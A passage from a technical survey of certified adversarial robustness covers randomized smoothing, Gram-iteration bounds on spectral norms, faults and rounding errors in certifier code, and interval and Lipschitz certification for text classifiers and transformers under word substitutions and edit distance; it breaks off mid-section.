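Randomized smoothing gives ℓ2 certificates, so its scores can be compared with those of Lipschitz networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of the ImageNet images they tested at radius 1, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. Later smoothing methods improve the results further by removing the added noise with a diffusion model before classifying. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 73.2%, while the smoothed classifier that Leino and colleagues compared with GloRo certified 64.2%, though newer smoothed classifiers may do better.

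The higher accuracy at radius 1 takes far more computation per image. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and p is a lower limit, estimated from the sample, on how often the winning class appears. Even if all n noisy copies receive the same class, p is only α^(1/n), where α is the accepted probability of error. With α = 0.001, a thousand copies can certify a radius of at most 2.5σ, and 100,000 copies a radius of at most 3.8σ.

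Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses because of this error probability, which is usually at most 0.1% per image. They add that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. But by the formula, when all copies agree, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. The greater obstacle is that each image needs thousands of evaluations, so most studies certify at most 1,000 test images. A score of 40% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

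| Method | Usual distance | Guarantee | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | ℓ∞ | deterministic | about two network evaluations |
| Interval-based training with branch and bound | ℓ∞ | deterministic | up to 1,000 seconds |
| Lipschitz margin | ℓ2 | deterministic | one network evaluation |
| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2 | holds with a chosen probability | 10,000 to 100,000 network evaluations |

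### Bounding the spectral norm from above

The margin certificate divides the margin by a Lipschitz bound, so a bound that is 10% too low makes every radius 11% too large. Power iteration approaches spectral norms from below. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, measured the error of power iteration on 100 random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The estimates were 3.3% too low on average after ten iterations and 0.14% too low after a hundred. In a 20-layer network, underestimating each layer's norm by 3.3% would roughly halve the product bound and nearly double every certified radius.

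Gram iteration, which they proposed instead, approaches the norm from above. It starts with A₀ = W and repeats

Aₖ₊₁ = AₖᵀAₖ.

Each round squares the singular values. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. Undoing the n squarings gives

‖W‖ ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

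The result is an upper bound after any number of rounds, so stopping early makes the certified radii smaller but never too large. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. For diag(2, 0.5), the bound is 2.062 at the start, 2.002 after one round and 2.000004 after two. On the random matrices, ten rounds gave a bound only 0.0007% too high and took less than a fifth of the time of a hundred rounds of power iteration. A program has to rescale the matrix in each round to keep its entries from overflowing and undo the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound.

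The bound tightens more slowly when the largest singular values are equal, as they are in an orthogonal matrix. For one with 512 rows, ten rounds give a bound of 1.003 instead of 1, which lowers the radius slightly but leaves the certificate sound. Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction also need this check if they rely on a truncated series or on stored matrices that can drift from orthogonality.

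For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the matrix at each spatial frequency and take the largest result. This assumes that the image wraps around at its edges, whereas most networks surround it with zeros. Their table for an 18-layer ImageNet network lists one layer at 4.39, below the reference of 4.41 computed with zero padding, although they write that their values always exceeded the reference. The reference came from power iteration, which does not overestimate, so 4.39 is too low for that layer with zero padding. Adding a wide enough border of zeros to the image before computing the frequencies avoids the error, because the zero-padded convolution is then part of a wrapped convolution on a larger image.

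Using power iteration as one step in a longer calculation can make an intended upper bound too low. In the same table, an earlier method that did this returned 2.03 for a layer whose norm is 2.05.

### Errors in the certifying program

A certificate can be wrong even when its formula is correct, if the program departs from the formula. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) identify three such faults in the GloRo code published by Leino and colleagues.

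The most serious error was in the power iteration. After each round, the program divided a vector by its length, adding 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with tiny weights, the vector could be shorter than 10⁻⁹, so the division left it too short and the estimated norm came out too low.

To exploit the fault, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST without robust training. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. Since ReLU(x/2) is half of ReLU(x), these changes cancel and the network still computes the same function. GloRo's code nevertheless reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ℓ2 radius 1.58. An attack within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

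Another fault was that, when looking for the winning class's closest rival, the program excluded every class whose score equalled the winner's instead of only the winner. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained and the program certified the prediction at any radius, although the input lay exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs with a gradient search. The remaining fault occurred with weights near the smallest number that the format can represent at full precision. The program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 for them, which also led it to certify every prediction at any radius.

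Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and Dafny verified that it never certifies a non-robust prediction. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrix norms and that the network itself computes exactly. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each prediction then took about eight milliseconds.

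For networks trained in good faith, the verified scores were almost the same as GloRo's. Certified accuracy fell by 0.01 points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. These faults therefore probably had little effect on GloRo's published results, but GloRo's code is unsafe for certifying a network from an untrusted source.

### Rounding

Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. This rounding can make a computed radius slightly larger than the true one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples in the gap between the two. Their search moves straight towards the decision boundary and then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers. It succeeded on up to 23% of MNIST images for a linear classifier and up to 15% for a neural network.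 These rates count a change as allowed if its length, also computed with rounding, does not exceed the computed radius. When they instead required an upper bound on the true length to be within that radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

Most of these examples lie almost exactly at the certified radius, so they hardly affect a benchmark score, but they refute the claim that no such example exists. Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues' attack still worked in some cases after they had subtracted 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic with every limit rounded outwards, which makes the lower limit of the computed radius safe to report.

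This protects the certifier's calculation, but the network also rounds when it classifies an image. Murray showed that, therefore, even the exact certifier written in Dafny can issue false certificates. For three networks trained in the usual way for robustness and run in 32-bit arithmetic, a search found counterexamples only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, no certified test image had a counterexample among ordinary images with 256 brightness levels.

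Someone can design the weights to make the error large. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which units are active, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in the hidden units. The network kept 98.3% clean accuracy and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but an attack found ordinary images that refuted 24 of these certificates. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks made at least 2.5% and 7.9% of their certificates false.

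A larger Lipschitz constant cannot repair this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certificate instead subtracts the possible rounding errors from the margin. It requires

m − Kε − E₀ − E₁ > 0,

where m is the computed lead over a rival, K is the Lipschitz constant of that score difference in exact arithmetic, E₀ bounds the rounding error at the original image, and E₁ bounds it at any image in the perturbation set. Both errors count because the proof goes from the computed scores at the original image to the exact ones, uses the Lipschitz bound to reach the changed image, and then returns to computed scores there. The certificate also checks that no number overflows. It rejected every known false certificate.

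The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for 32-bit networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured values to tighten the error bounds.

| Images | ℓ2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

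The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the error bounds grow with the length of the input vector. CIFAR-10 image vectors are on average about 200 times as long as the radius to be certified, compared with 35 times for handwritten characters. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since a network with the same hidden layers lost less than one point on the characters. DeepPoly lost even more on the CIFAR-10 network, falling from 41.3% to 3.0%, although Murray counted only part of its rounding error.

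Murray cut the time needed to calculate the new certificate for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 20 seconds by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven bound on its rounding error. A proof checker verified the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

At 16-bit precision, neither this method nor DeepPoly certified any images. This matters for large networks, which often use 16-bit arithmetic to save time. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than the one Murray tested. Many processors add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the error, but Murray's theory does not yet cover this case. The Lipschitz scores in the earlier tables, including LipNeXt's, do not account for rounding when the network runs.

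### Attacking the certified images

Attacking the same images at the same radius is a simple way to test all these steps together, because certified accuracy can never exceed adversarial accuracy if both are computed correctly. The manipulated MNIST network failed this test, with a certified accuracy of 98.4% and an adversarial accuracy of at most 13.2%.

Comparing only certified and adversarial accuracy can miss smaller errors. If a certifier wrongly certified 2% of the images but failed to certify another 10% that are robust, its certified accuracy would still be below the adversarial accuracy. Attacking each certified image is a better check. A single success indicates a fault, provided that the changed image lies within the radius and that the attack and the certifier prepare images in the same way. This matters for cases like the network with the added million, where only one in 400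 certificates had a known counterexample. If the attack finds nothing, the certificates may still be wrong.

The gap between certified and adversarial accuracy is the share of images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.7% of predictions on their MNIST network, and attacks failed to change 97.5%, which leaves only 1.8% undecided. On CIFAR-10, they certified 46.1% of predictions and attacks changed at least 33.4%, which leaves 20.5% undecided. Murray takes this wider gap as a sign that the global Lipschitz bound is loose on CIFAR-10, but a weak attack would also leave a wide gap.

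A tighter verifier or a stronger attack can show which explanation is right. For the MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, branch and bound closed almost all of the gap that interval bounds had left. When no better verifier can handle a network, comparing certified accuracies may not show which of two networks is truly more robust. For example, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 108/255, AOL certifies 49.0% of images and the medium-sized BRONet certifies 40.4%, but BRONet's true robust accuracy could be as high as 62.6%.

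## Applying interval bounds to text

A photograph has a fixed number of pixel values, and each can change by a tiny amount. Texts vary in length, and a word can only change into another word. A small change to a text therefore means a replaced word or a typing error, and the perturbation set is a finite collection of other texts. Running the classifier on all of them would give an exact answer, but there are usually far too many. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word of a film review with a similar one, which gave the median review 10³¹ variants.

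### Boxes around word embeddings

Neural networks for text first look up a vector of real numbers, called an embedding, for each word or character. IBP can start from these vectors. At each position in the text, the lower limit for a coordinate is its smallest value among the embeddings of the allowed words, and the upper limit is its largest. Together the limits form the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings.

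Suppose "fine", "good" and "nice" have the embeddings (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). The smallest axis-aligned box around them is the unit square. It includes the point (1, 0), which is far from all three words and might be the embedding of "awful". A certificate based on this box has to hold at that point too. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees puts the three words on a single axis, and the box shrinks to the line segment between them.

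Jia and colleagues used training to find such coordinates. They passed fixed, pretrained embeddings through a learned linear layer and a ReLU, and built the boxes around the results. Their convolutional network then reached over 72% certified accuracy on held-out film reviews, but it never exceeded 52.2% without this layer or with the boxes built before it.

### Training against synonym substitutions

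Jia and colleagues allowed a word to be replaced by any of up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a separate set of embeddings, adjusted by other researchers to keep antonyms apart. At test time, they also excluded replacements that a language model scored as much less likely in context. They determined the allowed replacements from the original text, so an attacker could not drift from its meaning by replacing the same word repeatedly.

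A simpler defence would give the same embedding to all words linked by such replacements, directly or through a chain of other words. But this would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The interval rules for linear layers and ReLUs are enough for convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights along the text. Recurrent networks such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM) also need a rule for products. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a state of fixed size. It controls what to keep with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other values. The gate and the value it multiplies can both change with the input, so Jia and colleagues multiply each limit of the gate by each limit of the value and keep the smallest and largest of the four products. For a gate in [0.4,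 0.6] and a value in [−1, 2], the products are −0.4, 0.8, −0.6 and 1.2, so the result lies in [−0.6, 1.2].

They also covered attention, which combines vectors from different words in a weighted average. The softmax function computes the weights from scores by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. The resulting bound is exact for each weight on its own but ignores that the weights add up to 1. If two words have scores between 0 and 1, each weight can lie between 0.27 and 0.73. When both words carry the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but interval arithmetic puts it between 0.54 and 1.46.

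The training schedule came from image classifiers, but it gradually grows the boxes from the original word's embedding to full size instead of increasing ε. The weight of the worst-case loss also rises, to 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for the other task. Raising this weight gradually was unnecessary. With a constant weight, growing the boxes gradually instead of starting at full size raised the convolutional network's certified accuracy on held-out reviews from 65.3% to 74.5%. For the LSTM, the difference was only one point.

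The table gives test accuracies in per cent. IMDB contains film reviews, which the network classifies as positive or negative. In SNLI, the network decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second. The bag-of-words networks average or add up the embeddings regardless of word order. Data augmentation adds four randomly altered copies of each training text. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most damaging texts found so far.

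| Task | Network | Adversarial, ordinary training | Adversarial, data augmentation | Adversarial, interval training | Certified, interval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bag of words | 9.6 | 34.6 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| | Convolutional | 7.9 | 35.2 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| | LSTM | 6.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 40.5 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| | Attention | 40.3 | 70.8 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

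The certified and adversarial accuracies of the interval-trained networks differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, so the bounds were nearly tight. For networks trained in the other two ways, interval bounds certified at most 7.7% of the texts. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours.

Interval training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%, and the bag-of-words network's clean accuracy on SNLI from 83% to 79%. On IMDB, the interval-trained network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. This resembles the excess restriction in image networks.

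A classifier could also gain certified accuracy by relying on words that the attacker is not allowed to change, so Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from the reviews. However, 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no allowed replacement either, and some of the certified accuracy may still depend on them.

LSTMs did worst on the film reviews, possibly because the bounds get looser over a long sequence of steps. They can still learn to carry information robustly across short texts. In an artificial task, an LSTM had to detect whether the first and last words of a sequence of up to ten words matched, while an attacker could replace all the words in between. With interval training, it reached 100% certified accuracy.

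### Limiting the number of typing errors

It is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can replace every word, and for typing errors one usually wants to allow only a few. A box cannot express such a limit because it lets every position change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a smaller region, a simplex.

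Let x be the embeddings of the original text, written as one long vector, and let p₁, …, p_M be those of all texts with a single replacement. For at most δ replacements, the corners of the simplex are x and the points

x + δ(pₘ − x).

This covers two replacements because, with δ = 2, replacing symbols at two different positions gives the embeddings x + (pᵢ − x) + (pⱼ − x), the midpoint between the corners x + 2(pᵢ − x) and x + 2(pⱼ − x). In general, a text with δ replacements is the average of δ corners. The corners usually don't correspond to real texts.

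Huang and colleagues run every corner of this simplex through the network's first layer and record the smallest and largest value of each unit, since putting a box around the simplex first would again lose the limit on replacements. The recorded intervals are exact for the simplex, because a linear function on a simplex takes its extreme values at corners and a ReLU never reverses the order of values. Only the later layers use ordinary interval arithmetic.

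Suppose a first-layer unit sums five numbers, one from each of five characters, and replacing a character changes its number by up to 1. A box around the embeddings allows the sum to change by up to 5. Checking the corners instead limits the change to 1 for one replacement and 3 for three.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes the box as enclosing the output of the pooling layer, where the network combines the results from all positions. Forming the box only at this layer also avoids using separate intervals for each position, which would let all positions shift together even though one replaced character affects only the few whose windows include it.

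Huang and colleagues say that verification takes two passes through the network, as for images, but this leaves out the first layer, which has to process all M + 1 corners. That was manageable in their character-level tests because they allowed only one possible typing error for each character, which was to hit a particular neighbouring key.

These perturbation sets were small enough to check every perturbed text, which gives the true robust accuracy. For image networks, this usually can't be computed. The next table shows percentages for film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) with up to three typing errors, and for news texts on four topics from AG News with up to two typing errors. The attack, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose replacements.

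| Training | SST, clean | SST, adversarial | SST, true robust | AG News, clean | AG News, adversarial | AG News, true robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| Interval | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On SST, the adversarially trained network looks slightly more robust than the interval-trained one when both are tested with an attack. Checking every altered text removes almost two thirds of the adversarially trained network's apparent robustness, because the attack missed simple typing errors such as "sern" for "seen".

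For up to three synonym replacements on SST, the difference was much smaller. Interval training reached 76.5% true robust accuracy and 81.7% clean accuracy, compared with 74.6% and 85.0% for adversarial training. The largest perturbation set had 5,136 texts, compared with 1.4 million for typing errors, so there were fewer texts that the attack could miss.

The choice of embeddings also matters, because synonyms with distant embeddings make the simplex large. When Huang and colleagues switched to embeddings that place synonyms closer together, interval bounds could certify up to 33.2% more examples, even with ordinary training. All their networks had a single convolutional layer, and they expected the bounds to be looser for deeper networks.

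### Programmable transformations in LSTMs

Both methods assume that the text keeps its length. LSTMs can avoid this restriction because their state has the same size however many words they have read. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes two ways to certify recurrent networks. POPQORN bounds the products in a trained LSTM's gates between planes, which is tighter than using intervals but slow. ARC, introduced by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni in 2021, certifies LSTMs against transformations that the user specifies as small programs, and can also train LSTMs to be certifiably robust to them.

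A specification might allow an attacker to delete at most two stop words (common words such as "the"), duplicate one word and replace one word with a synonym. ARC avoids going through all the resulting texts by grouping the ones that have reached the same point. Consider deletions alone. Let B(i, k) be a box containing every state the LSTM can be in after i words of the original text, k of which the attacker has deleted. If word i is a stop word, B(i, k) is the smallest box around two sets:

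- the states that result from reading word i in a state from B(i − 1, k)
- the states in B(i − 1, k − 1), where the attacker deletes word i and the state does not change.

For any other word, only the first set exists. A text of n words with at most k deletions needs about n(k + 1) boxes, whereas the number of possible texts grows roughly as nᵏ. The final boxes give bounds on the class scores, which can be used directly in a training loss. Merging loosens the bounds because each box also contains states that no allowed text produces.

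*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends this approach to a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It rewrites the attention in a one-layer transformer as a two-layer recurrent network, then trains and verifies the model against programmable transformations.

### Verifying transformers after training

Most other work on transformers only verifies finished networks, which is harder because training has not made them easy to bound. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the first such verifier in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. The verifier's perturbation set is a ball around the embeddings of one or two words.

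A transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the input at each position. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output at each position is the weighted sum of all the values. Attention therefore multiplies quantities that all depend on the same changed word, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent.

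Shi and colleagues carry linear functions of the changed embeddings instead, as CROWN does for image networks. For a product qk, suppose q is at least l_q and k lies between l_k and u_k. Since (q − l_q)(k − l_k) cannot be negative, multiplying it out gives

qk ≥ l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k.

In the same way, (q − l_q)(u_k − k) ≥ 0 gives the upper bound

qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k.

Suppose q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t, where t lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − t², so its true range is 0.75 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds q and k separately between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives the product a range of 0.25 to 2.25. The linear lower bound is exactly 0.75 because t cancels, and the linear upper bound is 1.25 + t, which is at most 1.75. For softmax, Shi and colleagues bound the exponential and the reciprocal above and below with straight lines and treat the division as another product.

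CROWN's backward pass would be slow in attention layers, because every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues use a forward pass through those layers and a backward pass elsewhere. On small transformers trained on Yelp reviews, this certified almost the same ℓ2 radius as a fully backward method (0.946 versus 0.947) in 26 seconds instead of 140. A fully forward method took 12 seconds but certified a radius of only 0.599.

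The table gives ℓ2 radii for changes to one word, averaged over ten test texts per dataset. The last column is the distance to the closest word that changes the prediction, so no certified radius can exceed it.

| Data | Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Closest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
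| | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each added layer shrinks the radius that interval bounds can certify by a factor of several hundred or more. The radius from linear bounds shrinks far less, but with three layers on Yelp it is only 7% of the distance to the closest harmful word. A synonym is covered only if its embedding lies within this radius of the original word's. Shi and colleagues also simplified the network's normalisation layers to get tighter bounds, and considered large pretrained transformers too hard to verify.

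Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, used zonotopes to track dependence more closely. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached from a centre by moving along each of several directions by an amount between −1 and 1. These amounts act as shared variables, so if two units depend on the same one, its effects can cancel when the units are combined, and linear layers lose no precision.

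In the example, let t = 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1. Multiplying 1 + 0.5e by 1 − 0.5e cancels the linear terms and leaves 1 − 0.25e². A zonotope has no squared terms, so we replace e² with its range, 0 to 1, which gives the exact limits, 0.75 and 1. The same cancellation helps with softmax if we write a weight as 1 / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ), because variables shared by two scores partly cancel in their difference.

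An ordinary zonotope encloses an ℓ2 ball only loosely, so Bonaert and colleagues added variables whose joint ℓ1 or ℓ2 length is limited. Their verifier, DeepT, certified radii that were on average 28 times those of the best earlier method. It also certified transformers on long texts in which every word may be replaced with a synonym. Checking each possible version of a text separately would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. *GaLileo* (2024) returned to linear bounds but derived them for softmax as a whole instead of piece by piece. Its radii were up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues' method, with similar running time.

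Depth remains the main obstacle. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result for BERT, a large pretrained transformer, because the intervals grow exponentially from layer to layer. More precise shapes can fail too. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), passing such a shape through a four-layer toy transformer one layer at a time certified 12.5% of the tested properties at layer 2 and none at layer 3. Approximating all the earlier layers by one linear function restored the certificates, but the method estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points, so the bound is not guaranteed to be sound.

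### Why boxes fail for edit distance

Substitutions from synonym lists and neighbouring keys leave out most typing errors. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is more general. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Interval bounds work poorly for all three kinds of edit.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that if an attacker may replace the character at any position with any other, the box at each position has to contain the embeddings of the whole alphabet. Together, the boxes then contain every text of that length. With a 26-letter alphabet, only 101 strings are within one replacement of "good", counting "good" itself, but the box around them contains all 456,976 four-letter strings, including "poor". Interval bounds can therefore certify a text only if the classifier assigns the same class to every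 text of that length.

Insertions and deletions are harder to handle, because a box has a fixed number of coordinates and these edits change the length of the text. Padding every text with blanks to a common length makes the number of coordinates constant, but a single edit can still widen the box at every position. For example, deleting the first letter of "great film" moves every other character one place to the left, which puts a different character in each of the ten positions.

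Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore adapted the method of Huang and colleagues. They run every text within one edit of the original through the convolution and the pooling layer, whose output has the same size for texts of any length, and draw the box around the results. This works only for one edit, because scaling the simplex by δ relied on the effects of separate replacements adding up in the embeddings, and an insertion also moves all the characters after it.

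Even one edit can produce a very large set of texts. If each character has only one permitted typing error, a text of n characters has n + 1 versions, including the original. If any character from an alphabet of a characters can be inserted or used as a replacement, and any character can be deleted, there are n(a − 1) replacements, n(a − 1) + a distinct insertions and up to n deletions. For 200 characters and an alphabet of 60, that is almost 24,000 texts instead of 201. The table shows the largest set for any test text in the two studies. SST-2 is the two-class version of SST.

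| Data | One keyboard typo (Huang and colleagues) | One edit of any kind (Abad Rocamora and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 206 | 33,742 |
| AG News | 722 | 85,686 |

Training on these bounds would require passing tens of thousands of texts through the first layers for each training example, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues used IBP only to verify finished networks. Even for verification, IBP saves no time, because running the whole classifier on each of the texts takes about as long and gives the exact answer.

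## Training text classifiers to be 1-Lipschitz in edit distance

Checking every text within one edit of a news item takes tens of thousands of runs of the classifier, and checking every text within two edits takes hundreds of millions. A Lipschitz constant for edit distance makes this search unnecessary. If one edit never changes the margin by more than G, then k edits change it by at most kG, and a text with a margin above kG keeps its class under any k edits. As with images, such a certificate needs only one run of the classifier. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, LipsLev, for convolutional networks that read text one character at a time.

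### A distance for sequences of vectors

Edit distance compares strings of characters, but after the embedding layer a network works with sequences of real-valued vectors. Counting edits is of little use for these sequences, because two vectors that differ only in the tenth decimal place would count as a full replacement. A filter eight characters wide would also turn one replaced character into eight replaced vectors, however small its weights. The usual ℓ2 distance does not work either, because texts of different lengths produce sequences of different lengths.

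LipsLev therefore measures changes inside the network by ERP distance, short for edit distance with real penalty, which comes from work on time series. It allows the same three kinds of edit but charges for their size:

- replacing the vector a with the vector b costs ‖a − b‖
- inserting or deleting the vector v costs ‖v‖.

The ERP distance between two sequences is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. Let a₁ and b₁ be the first vectors of the sequences A and B, and let A′ and B′ be what remains after removing them. Then d(A, B) is the smallest of

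‖a₁‖ + d(A′, B), ‖b₁‖ + d(A, B′) and ‖a₁ − b₁‖ + d(A′, B′).

If one sequence is empty, the distance is the sum of the norms of the vectors in the other. The distance between the sequences (1, 2, −1) and (1, −1) is 2, because the smallest edit that makes them equal is deleting the 2, which has norm 2.

ERP distance equals ordinary edit distance when each character is a vector with a single 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and the norm is the largest absolute entry. Each insertion, deletion or replacement then counts as exactly 1.

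### The bound, layer by layer

LipsLev covers classifiers with an embedding layer, one or more convolutional layers with ReLUs, a pooling layer that sums the vectors from all positions, and a linear output layer. The aim is to limit how much each layer can enlarge a change.

One edit to the text inserts, deletes or replaces one embedding. Let M be the largest norm of any embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. One edit then moves the embedded text by an ERP distance of at most M, and k edits move it by at most kM.

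A convolution of width q has one weight matrix for each position in its window, K₁ to K_q. Every input vector appears in q overlapping windows and meets each matrix once. If a replacement changes an input vector by Δ, the outputs change by at most

(‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · ‖Δ‖

in total. This requires zeros on both sides of the text, so that the first and last characters also meet every matrix (without the padding, they would meet fewer and the bound would still hold).

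ReLU does not increase the ERP distance. It never moves two numbers further apart, and it maps zero to zero, so it cannot lengthen a vector that an edit inserts or deletes. Summing over positions does not increase the distance either. Replacing a with b adds b − a to the sum, and deleting v subtracts v, so the sum changes by at most the ERP distance.

The lead of class y over class z is the dot product of the pooled vector with w_y − w_z, the difference between the two classes' output weights. Multiplying the limits for a network with one convolutional layer gives

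G = M · (‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · ‖w_y − w_z‖.

Each further convolutional layer contributes another sum of matrix norms. One can use the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm for the vectors, with the dual norm (ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1, respectively) for the output weights.

(Luo and colleagues print the resulting condition with one class's score at the first text and another class's score at the second. If the two texts were the same, this would force all scores to be equal. The bound concerns the difference between two classes' scores, compared across the two texts.)

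### An example with one filter

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with c = 1, a = 2, t = −1 and r = 0.5. The convolution has one filter with the weights (0.5, 0.25), and the output weights of the two classes differ by 1. The largest embedding has size 2, but a and t are 3 apart, so M = 3. The constant is

G = 3 · (0.5 + 0.25) · 1 = 2.25.

With a zero on either side, "cat" becomes (0, 1, 2, −1, 0). For each neighbouring pair, the filter multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 0.25, then adds the results, giving 0.25, 1, 0.75 and −0.5. ReLU replaces the last value with zero, and the others add up to a margin of 2.0. Since this is below 2.25, the certificate does not cover even one edit.

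Repeating the word gives "catcat", whose margin of 3.75 exceeds 2.25 but not 4.5, so it certifies one edit. Inserting an r into "cat" gives "cart", whose margin is 2.375. The change of 0.375 is well within the bound.

The text "cat" is in fact robust to one edit. The 25 other texts within one edit of it, using these four letters, all have positive margins, from 0.5 for "ct" and "ctt" to 3.75 for "caa". No single edit changes the margin of "cat" by more than 1.75. But no smaller constant holds for the whole classifier, because changing "aaa" to "ata" lowers the margin from 4.5 to 2.25. The certificate for "cat" fails because it has to allow for the most harmful edit to any text.

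To certify k edits, the margin must be strictly greater than kG. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' formula for the certified radius divides the margin by G and rounds down, so it also accepts a margin of exactly kG. For example, if a classifier's margin is the number of times the letter "a" occurs, then G = 1. The text "a" has a margin of 1, so the formula certifies one edit, but deleting the letter leaves a tie between the classes. The slides for their conference talk give the correct strict inequality. Margins that are exact multiples of G should be rare in trained networks, and requiring the strict inequality has no downside.

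### Insertions and deletions with wide filters

The convolution step has a more serious fault. The argument above works for replacements, which leave every other character in place. LipsLev uses the same factor for insertions and deletions, but these also change which characters share a window.

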